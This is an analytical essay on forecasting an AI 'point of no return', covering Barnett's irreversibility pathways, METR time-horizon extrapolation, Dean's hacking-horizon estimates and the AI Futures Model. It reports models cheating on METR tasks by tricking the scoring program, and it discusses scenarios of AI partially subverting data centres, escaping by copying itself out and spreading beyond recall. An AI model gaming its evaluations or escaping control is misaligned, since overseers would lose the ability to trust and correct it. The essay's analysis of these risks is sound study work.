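In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks when governments would become unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. This question is narrower and easier to study. People might still control every AI system at that point, and safety research might still succeed afterwards, so Barnett's point of no return could come well before Kokotajlo's.

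Peter Barnett works at the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper concludes that the only acceptable course is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its views, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't step in. This background probably influences which dangers Barnett takes seriously. But a government can want an off switch without intending to use it, so his argument needs weaker assumptions than the case for a halt does.

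He judges what would make restraint impossible by considering a treaty he helped to draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and inspect one another. People could go on using existing models. The plan concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it.

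Barnett then lists 15 developments, which he calls pathways, that would make this plan harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and grades how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new production | |
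| Limits on training | | Developers train models across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new approaches need far less computing power for training |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases or steals one; someone releases one that can survive by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

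Kokotajlo's example of profitable AI that politicians are afraid to restrain belongs in the bottom row, and Barnett grades nothing in that row as almost impossible to reverse. The grades are Barnett's own judgement, and the paper includes no measurements to support them.

Subverted monitoring is an example of what he means by reversible. Under the treaty, inspectors would use technical checks on the chips to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an approved one. If someone finds a way to fake the results, or rival governments merely suspect it, governments can fall back on cruder methods because the chips are still in known buildings. They can demand to see everything the chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that there is no power. Switching them off would be expensive, because the economy would lose the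 AI that ran on them, but the plan could continue.

Chips that governments have lost track of are harder to deal with. Smugglers leave few formal records. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Governments may make the problem worse by stockpiling chips before a ban or by keeping inspectors out of military sites. Even a country that has honestly counted all its chips must convince its rivals that the count is complete.

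If the world had ten million advanced chips and governments tracked 98% of them, the other 200,000 would still be more than enough to train a leading model. They would also become more dangerous each year, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability is falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. A hidden stock with a tenth of the power needed to train a dangerous model would become sufficient in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Barnett lists the loss of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse in his table, but he adds in the text that a wide enough spread might be effectively irreversible, without giving a number for how wide that would be.

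A trained model is even harder to take back. It is a set of numbers, called weights, which for the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training routinely creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save snapshots along the way. A developer could delete every copy but could not prove it, because that would require showing that no copy exists anywhere. Governments would then have to watch every cluster that could run the model, including very small ones.

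Barnett considers proving deletion an unsolved problem. If a company deleted every copy of a model, the danger from that model would be gone, but a rival government couldn't know this and might refuse to hold back its own programme. The grade therefore reflects distrust between states as much as the technology itself, and a reliable way to verify deletion would change it.

One pathway can also lead to another. According to Barnett's table, eight of the other fourteen, including subverted monitoring, could directly cause someone to train a dangerous model. Governments might repair the monitoring within weeks but still be unable to undo what someone had trained in the meantime.

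### Which models count as dangerous

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or can substantially help develop another model that does. He also includes any model that somebody could modify to do either.

Much of the right-hand column of the table depends on this definition. Three of its five pathways concern catastrophically dangerous models, and the other two matter mainly because they would let people train such models with less computing power. Developers already use AI to write code for its successors, so on a broad reading of "substantially", governments passed this point some time ago. Barnett can't mean that, because he says existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Later in the paper he describes the relevant models as those that can automate AI research *sufficiently* to lead to a directly harmful one, which is a stricter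 test. On the narrowest reading, only models that could cause a catastrophe themselves would count, and the first might be many years away. Someone who thinks no such model will ever exist can accept Barnett's reasoning and still see little reason to worry about losing the option.

Barnett's other findings don't depend on the definition. Smuggled chips would be just as hard to find if the models trained on them were harmless, and a developer still couldn't prove that it had deleted one. Governments that only wanted to slow development, or to require certain safety techniques, would need much the same monitoring. Barnett accepts that the monitoring would be less useful to governments content with lower levels of safety, such as those that rely mainly on legal liability.

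### Irreversible is not the same as catastrophic

When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and nobody can recall every copy. Whether releasing a harmful model is also a point of no return depends on what people can still do about the harm. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, attackers will use it, but so will the people who repair the software, and the worst may be over once they have caught up. But if a model helps people make a new pathogen, developing a vaccine could take far longer than making the pathogen. If both models could do catastrophic damage, Barnett would grade their release the same, because he asks whether governments can still restrain a model, not whether society can defend itself. In both cases the harm would be misuse, because people would be directing the copies.

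An AI could also spread by itself irreversibly and do very little damage. The 2024 interim report chaired by Bengio says that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". It compares them to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Barnett similarly expects that some AI systems able to copy themselves and survive might be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

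The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* no longer makes the comparison with viruses. It uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and it concentrates on the particularly severe ones. But it still describes scenarios of varying severity, up to human extinction, which some experts consider plausible. The newer edition differs from the older one in emphasis but does not contradict it.

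*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a classification that separates severity from persistence, or how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A "deviation" is mild and easy to stop. A "bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can end it, while a "strict" one is both severe and persistent. The classification leaves out the combination of mild and persistent, where the virus-like AI belongs. This gap matters to a forecaster, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to rank dangers. A forecaster who showed that AI would be able to spread beyond recall by 2028 would have dated something irreversible, but would still need a separate argument that it would be a catastrophe.

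A mild case might worsen, because an AI that survives attempts to remove it is adapting and may acquire new abilities in the process. Gruetzemacher adds that if recovery is impossible, the result is likely to be a worse future that lasts indefinitely, though not necessarily a catastrophe. If the AI proved dangerous, governments might consider shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded.

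### Losing influence gradually

Kokotajlo admitted that influence over the future might fade over several years rather than disappear in a single day, and that this might already have begun. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that loss of control is a matter of degree, and notes that early writers on AI safety mostly treated it as a threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gradual, *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they can no longer direct events. This can happen without any AI having goals. The report's section on loss of control focuses instead on the *active* kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

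Suppose an electricity company lets AI schedule its power stations from 2028 and stops training human controllers. In 2029 it could return to manual control within days. By 2035 most of the old controllers have retired, and by 2045 nobody at the company knows how to do the job. The company has clearly lost the option by then, but nobody could say on which day it did. A regulator could choose a date by convention, such as the first year in which switching back would take more than six months, and outsiders could check it. This would be a useful warning level, even though the change would not become irreversible in that particular year.

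A whole society is harder to judge than one company, because it can retrain people and import skills but has far more systems to disentangle. Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Gruetzemacher thinks dependence could go so far that people lose survival skills or can't agree to switch the systems off. Neither estimates how long that would take.

### Why nobody can date it

Barnett concedes that his pathways have no clear points of no return, although his title suggests a window with a closing time. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Nor can anyone tell before training what a model will be able to do, or measure whether a model could by itself set off the research that leads to a catastrophically dangerous one. Barnett warns that governments may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar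 difficulty with capability thresholds. Even if experts agreed on them, abilities might combine in unexpected ways, making it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, which is a separate argument about how to behave under uncertainty.

Forecasters can still date events that people can count or test, such as the year in which AI first completes two-month research tasks. But even if the forecast is sound, calling that year a point of no return assumes that people could not recover afterwards, and no public data can support that assumption. Forecasters can say at most that people have until that year if the chosen threshold is the one that matters. Hinton gave a year without a threshold, so it is best read as an experienced scientist's judgement. Without data on whether people could recover, nobody has good grounds to be sure that the point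 of no return is decades away, or that the world has not already passed it.

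## Extending a measured trend to a date

Forecasters who want a date from public data usually start with METR's time horizon. It has grown fairly steadily since 2019, and it is measured in hours of human work, so anyone can roughly understand a threshold of "a month" or "a year". The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain.

### From timed people to a trend

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two attempts take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For tasks without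 reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and a computer can score all of them.

METR runs each model six times on every task and checks the results for cheating before it fits the success curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. This is equivalent to saying that the chance of success on a task of length t is

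p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here H is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the model completes a third of the tasks that are twice as long as H, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of H. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then reach even 80% reliability only on tasks of two hours or less.

The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

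METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried a trend that adds the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic curve, which grows ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date. Neither fitted the data up to March 2025 as well as steady doubling.

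The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A few months earlier, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave a historical figure of around 210 days, with 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. A short window shows a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so a single unusual release can skew the estimate. The 89-day figure may also be slightly too low, because METR corrected a fitting error in March, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to a fifth.

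### The formula and what it gives

Let H0 be the horizon of a leading model on date t0, H* the threshold, and d the doubling time. Then

crossing date = t0 + d × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. For example, going from 12 hours to 96 hours takes three doublings, or 267 days if each doubling takes 89 days.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Two convenient thresholds are a working month (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours), which is 7.4 doublings away.

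| Doubling time | Basis | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | Close to the original seven months | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the projected date for the nearer threshold by 15 months and for the farther one by 29, because any error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold.

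An error in the threshold, by contrast, shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the trend needs another 3.3 doublings to reach it, which adds about 10 months at the fastest rate in the table and 23 months at the slowest. Errors of this size are quite possible, since thresholds are largely matters of judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026), now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In early 2026 he cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

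By the same arithmetic, small errors in the horizon change the date only a little. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample". METR agrees that its times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project, while an expert doing the same work in her own job would. If she would need half the time, the model's true horizon would be half the published figure, and the crossing date would be one doubling later, or three to seven months. The doubling time would stay the same if the bias were equal for short and long tasks. If the bias grows with task length, the trend itself is wrong, which is a much more serious problem.

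The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

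This matters for the dates in the table because leading models passed through the easy stretch quite recently. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. A line fitted from 2023 or 2024 includes those easy doublings and may make later ones look easier than they are. But growth did not obviously slow once models had left the easy stretch. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later.

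METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal research, published on 5 November, also gives a reason to expect faster progress. Scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69, and the 2,000-hour threshold would be reached in June 2027 instead of September 2028. Nobody has established that horizons follow the index so closely, but the example shows how much the projected date depends on d staying constant, and recursive self-improvement would change d.

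### What has been measured by December 2026

By 4 December 2026, ten months after Opus 4.6, the best model's horizon should be about 126 hours if the doubling time is 89 days, 59 hours if it is 131 days, and 33 hours if it is 207 days. These differences should be large enough to tell the three trends in the table apart, but all three horizons are above 16 hours, and METR has warned since May that its measurements above that length are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using.

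The warning follows from METR's method. To find where a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

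With a doubling time of 89 days and a starting value at the top of that interval, 66 hours, AI would have reached the working-month threshold in June 2026. Starting from the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, it would do so in April 2027.

Cheating has made the starting value even less certain. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which moves any crossing date by 13 months at the fastest of the three rates and by two years and seven months at the slowest. Sol had already passed the working-month threshold by the highest figure, but by the lowest, no model would pass it until mid-2027, even at the fastest rate. It is not obvious how to count the cheating, because a model that tricks the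 scoring program has shown considerable skill without doing the task. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

METR has since added harder tasks, including some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. These should raise the longest time horizon METR can measure, although an error in such an estimate would also make the measured horizon wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

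Other new tasks call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked them to design tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. If the chosen threshold involves deciding what research to do next, extending the programming trend may give a date well before AI can do that work.

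For comparison with real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, with a doubling time of five months.

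This is a rough calculation from two dates, but it separates the level from the rate. The rate lies between the 131-day and 207-day trends. The level is far below the 33 to 126 hours that the extrapolations give for now. Starting from this lower level, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in about May 2029. A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks within the same company. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

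*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November, concludes from such data that METR's graph and the forecasts built on it badly mislead people about what AI can do. It adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. The essay is right that a horizon on tidy test problems does not transfer to a company's daily work. METR compared fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on the tasks that matter for control were a hundred times shorter than on METR's tasks, a date based on METR's figures would be 6.6 doublings too early, which is 19 months at the fastest rate in the table and almost four years at the slowest.

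### The countdown to 9 October 2027

An anti-AI campaign website displays a clock counting down to 9 October 2027, after which it estimates that people will no longer be able to recover their oversight of AI. Unlike many warnings, the website shows how it arrived at the date. It relies on *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress.

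Dean's "hacking horizon" is the task length at which an AI can solve half of hacking tasks, where length is the time a top team of five professionals would need. The unit differs from METR's because five hours for the team is 25 hours of human work. Dean's values for the fictional leading American company appear below, with the doubling time each step implies.

| Date | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time since the previous date |
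|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 157 days |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 141 days |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 53 days |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 30 days |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 14 days |

The website quotes the last two values correctly. Its threshold of 3,000 hours comes from the same document, where Dean based it on a poll of ten people at an online session on AI security in January 2025. They considered an AI doing research in a data centre built to withstand the standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies. They estimated how long a hacking task the AI would have to be capable of before it could take over its own server, or copy itself out of the building. The results were 271 days and 303 days, which Dean rounds to about a year, or 3,000 hours.

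Going from 400 hours to 3,000 takes 2.9 doublings. At just under 14 days each, that is 40 days, which gives 9 October when counted from the end of August. But Dean's table gives only months, and if August and December mean the first day of each month, the same calculation gives 9 September. Dean wrote "around October 2027", which is as precise as his figures allow.

The more important assumption is that the horizon doubles every two weeks. Dean did not get this rate by extending a measured trend. He projected scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, up to the point where AI would solve them all. Beyond that, he assumed that hacking ability would follow the speed-up of AI research in the scenario, where research runs at 2 times its ordinary pace in December 2026, 25 times in August 2027 and 1,000 times in December 2027. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 141 days, the scenario's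 own pace for 2026, it would go from five hours this month to 3,000 hours in July 2030. Assuming recursive self-improvement therefore brings the date forward by nearly three years.

This also makes the date look more robust than it is, because with a doubling every two weeks, a tenfold error in the poll's threshold moves the result by only 45 days. The website acknowledges that events could move about five times faster or slower, which it calculates would put the date between February 2027 and late 2030. It still calls October 2027 the median, although Dean was following one branch of a scenario and did not present it as the middle of a probability distribution. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, October 2027 becomes roughly February 2029.

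Suppose an AI does reach 3,000 hours on the day of the deadline. Dean's "partial subversion" means that the AI controls enough computers to run unmonitored work, and that people either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the computers down completely. That would be a grave security failure, but not a point of no return if people noticed and could still shut the computers down. Escape, in which the AI copies itself to outside machines, would be harder to reverse, and Dean thinks it less likely to succeed. He estimates that an attempt's chance of success rises from 4% in August to 30% in December as the AI gets better at hacking, and his estimates would be higher if he did not also expect security to improve greatly. For partial subversion, they rise from 30% to 80%. Interpolating to 9 October gives about an even chance for partial subversion and roughly one in ten for escape.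 These are the chances that an attempt would succeed, and the AI would also need aims that lead it to try.

### From a horizon to a loss of control

No one has shown that any particular horizon, on software or on hacking, marks the loss of control. The thresholds of 167 and 2,000 hours in the worked example are simply a working month and a working year. The 3,000 hours did come from asking people about an escape, but only ten people were asked, and they were giving opinions about a system that did not exist.

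This step needs quite different evidence from METR's graph. Researchers could put AI systems with different horizons in a realistic, isolated data centre, with defenders trying to catch them, and record which ones got out and which ones people could still stop. Witkin quotes METR's statement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, and that having to compete with others would probably make the tasks harder. An AI trying to escape would face security staff, monitoring software and perhaps other AI systems, all of which may improve as it does. A threshold of 3,000 hours based on the defences of 2025 might therefore be too low for those of 2028. It could also be too high, if many weaker agents can do together what one cannot do alone.

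Kokotajlo defends the measure by saying that METR's trend "has its flaws" but is still the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of programming. This claim is reasonable, and narrower than the one critics sometimes attack. Unlike most benchmarks, which end at 100%, the time horizon can express how far beyond today's models a threshold lies, even when the current tasks are too easy to measure the horizon well. Programming is also a large part of AI research, so automating it is relevant to recursive self-improvement and, through that, to control. And when forecasters publish H0, H* and d, critics can change any of these values and see how far the date moves, which they can't do with Amodei's 6–12 months or Hinton's year.

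Kokotajlo's own use of the trend stays within that claim. In April he used it, together with other evidence, to reach a median estimate of mid-2028 for when a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up its AI. To get from that change inside a software company to a date for losing control, a forecaster would also have to estimate how quickly research would then speed up, what the resulting systems would try to do, and whether people could still stop them, none of which METR's graph measures.

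## Models, growth curves, surveys and clocks

METR's graph covers little beyond programming. The AI Futures Project's model goes further, from AI that writes code to AI that speeds up AI research, and then to superintelligence. Other forecasters fit curves to centuries of history, poll experts or the public, or set the hands of a symbolic clock. Few of these methods estimate when humans could lose control of AI, although people often quote the results as if they did.

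### How the AI Futures Model works

The central quantity in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds methods that need half as much power for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The model then works in four steps:

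1. Effective compute grows, because the developer buys more chips and its researchers improve the methods.
2. AI takes over more of the programming until it reaches the automated coder, the milestone that Kokotajlo dated with METR's trend, when a company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI.
3. AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the authors call research taste. Eventually a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors call this milestone a superhuman AI researcher.
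4. Faster research improves the methods sooner, which raises effective compute again. The cycle leads to AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, and then to superintelligence.

Several things slow the cycle down. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Since August the model has also included the time needed to train a new AI before an improved method has any effect.

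Nobody can yet measure how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The authors originally inferred it from METR's time horizon, but they were never sure which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They prefer the speed-up, and a simple version of that method needs only three numbers. Let U be the present speed-up, U* the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and d the time in which the excess over 1 doubles. Then

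arrival date = today + d × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

The formula uses the excess over 1 because a speed-up of exactly 1 means AI makes no difference. In August Kokotajlo put U at 2, d at five months and U* at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The data for U conflict. In an experiment, METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The formula gives May 2029 if U is 1.2 and September 2027 if U is 4.

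Anthropic's surveys also provide a value for d. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The adjusted estimate is about three and a half months, because the newest model in the survey was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With three and a half months, his date would be November 2027. The value of U* is a judgement, since no automated coder exists to measure, but it matters less, because using the full model's median of 32 would delay the date by less than four months.

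The three methods differ only in how they estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The authors took some encouragement from the similar dates the methods gave, but all three rest on the same assumptions about the later steps, so their agreement is no evidence about when superintelligence would arrive.

Their overall forecasts for the automated coder in August, which assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, were:

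| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who work on the same model therefore differed by more than two years in their medians and by 40 years at the 90% mark.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

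The forecasters changed their minds less than three months later, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week investigation that found Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

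Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. In the model, the superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder, so Lifland's August median of January 2030 for the automated coder is also out of date.

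The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may not hold, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a forecast date of July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks done by AI gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These methods agree quite well, but they rely heavily on information from one company, so an error in it could shift several of the dates together.

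The full model gives the earliest date, February 2027. That date comes from running the model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 this November. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But the present was so unlikely under the model that its structure may be wrong, and discarding most of the runs would not fix that. The paper looks for an explanation of the model's error but reaches no strong conclusion. It also reports that the date moves later if the runs must match the smaller speed-up of May as well.

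Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also lists things people mean by a "timeline", including the arrival of a capability, the point of no return and a visible takeover by AI. He thinks superintelligence might well arrive in 2027, but that it is possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

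Lifland was more pessimistic, writing that he was very worried people might no longer be in control of their future within 3 to 12 months, between February and November 2027. He reached this date by combining the model's results with a separate judgement that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher want what its developers want. An OpenAI employee who saw the remark complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence.

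### Does the research feedback sustain itself?

Progress could have doubled in speed over a year in several ways. Anthropic might have made one large jump or settled at a higher but steady rate, or the rate might still be rising because each model helps to build the next one sooner. Only a rate that is still rising would show that the feedback sustains itself.

The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from three internal models whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez says none of these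 can explain why it has lasted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will is disputed. She took no part in her colleagues' investigation.

AI can speed up research considerably without setting off an explosion, because research also gets harder as the easiest ideas are used up. Progress accelerates only if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI methods took 12 months and made research 50% faster. If the next doubling needs 20% more research, it will take 1.2/1.5 of the time, or just under ten months, and if the pattern continues, the one after that will take less than eight. If the next doubling needs 80% more research, it will take over 14 months, and progress will slow down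 even though AI is doing more of the work.

METR's findings leave room for doubt about this. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have exaggerated, or something else may be limiting progress, such as the computing power available for experiments. If computing power is the limit, making researchers still more productive will help less and less. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had the analysis of the bottlenecks removed from the public report.

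Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust the judgement of a small group of evaluators who are unsure themselves.

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an explosion is near, and his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticises METR's graph. His evidence from real work at OpenAI and Google is a good objection to forecasts that extend benchmark scores directly. It is a weaker objection to METR's report, because he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam and METR are partly describing different companies, and Anthropic might be moving faster.

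A second investigation would help more than further argument about the first. If METR returned to Anthropic next autumn and found progress still at about twice the old rate, the feedback would look weak. Progress at four times the old rate would be strong evidence that the feedback was compounding, but by then there might be little time left to act.

### Why some curves end on a date

In the example where research speeds up faster than it gets harder, each doubling of efficiency takes 80% as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 9.6, the third 7.7 and so on. The total never exceeds 60 months, so in theory efficiency would become infinite after five years. In practice, some limit, such as the time needed to train a model, would stop it first.

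An exponential curve becomes very steep but has a finite value on every date. The quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time, and infinitely many doublings would take forever. A forecaster who wants a date from the curve must therefore choose a threshold, as with METR's time horizon.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate is itself proportional to the size of the quantity:

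dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(T − t))

When N doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N grows without limit. The forecaster does not need to choose a threshold, because fitting the curve to the data gives T. This makes the date look more objective than it is, since it depends on the growth continuing in the same way.

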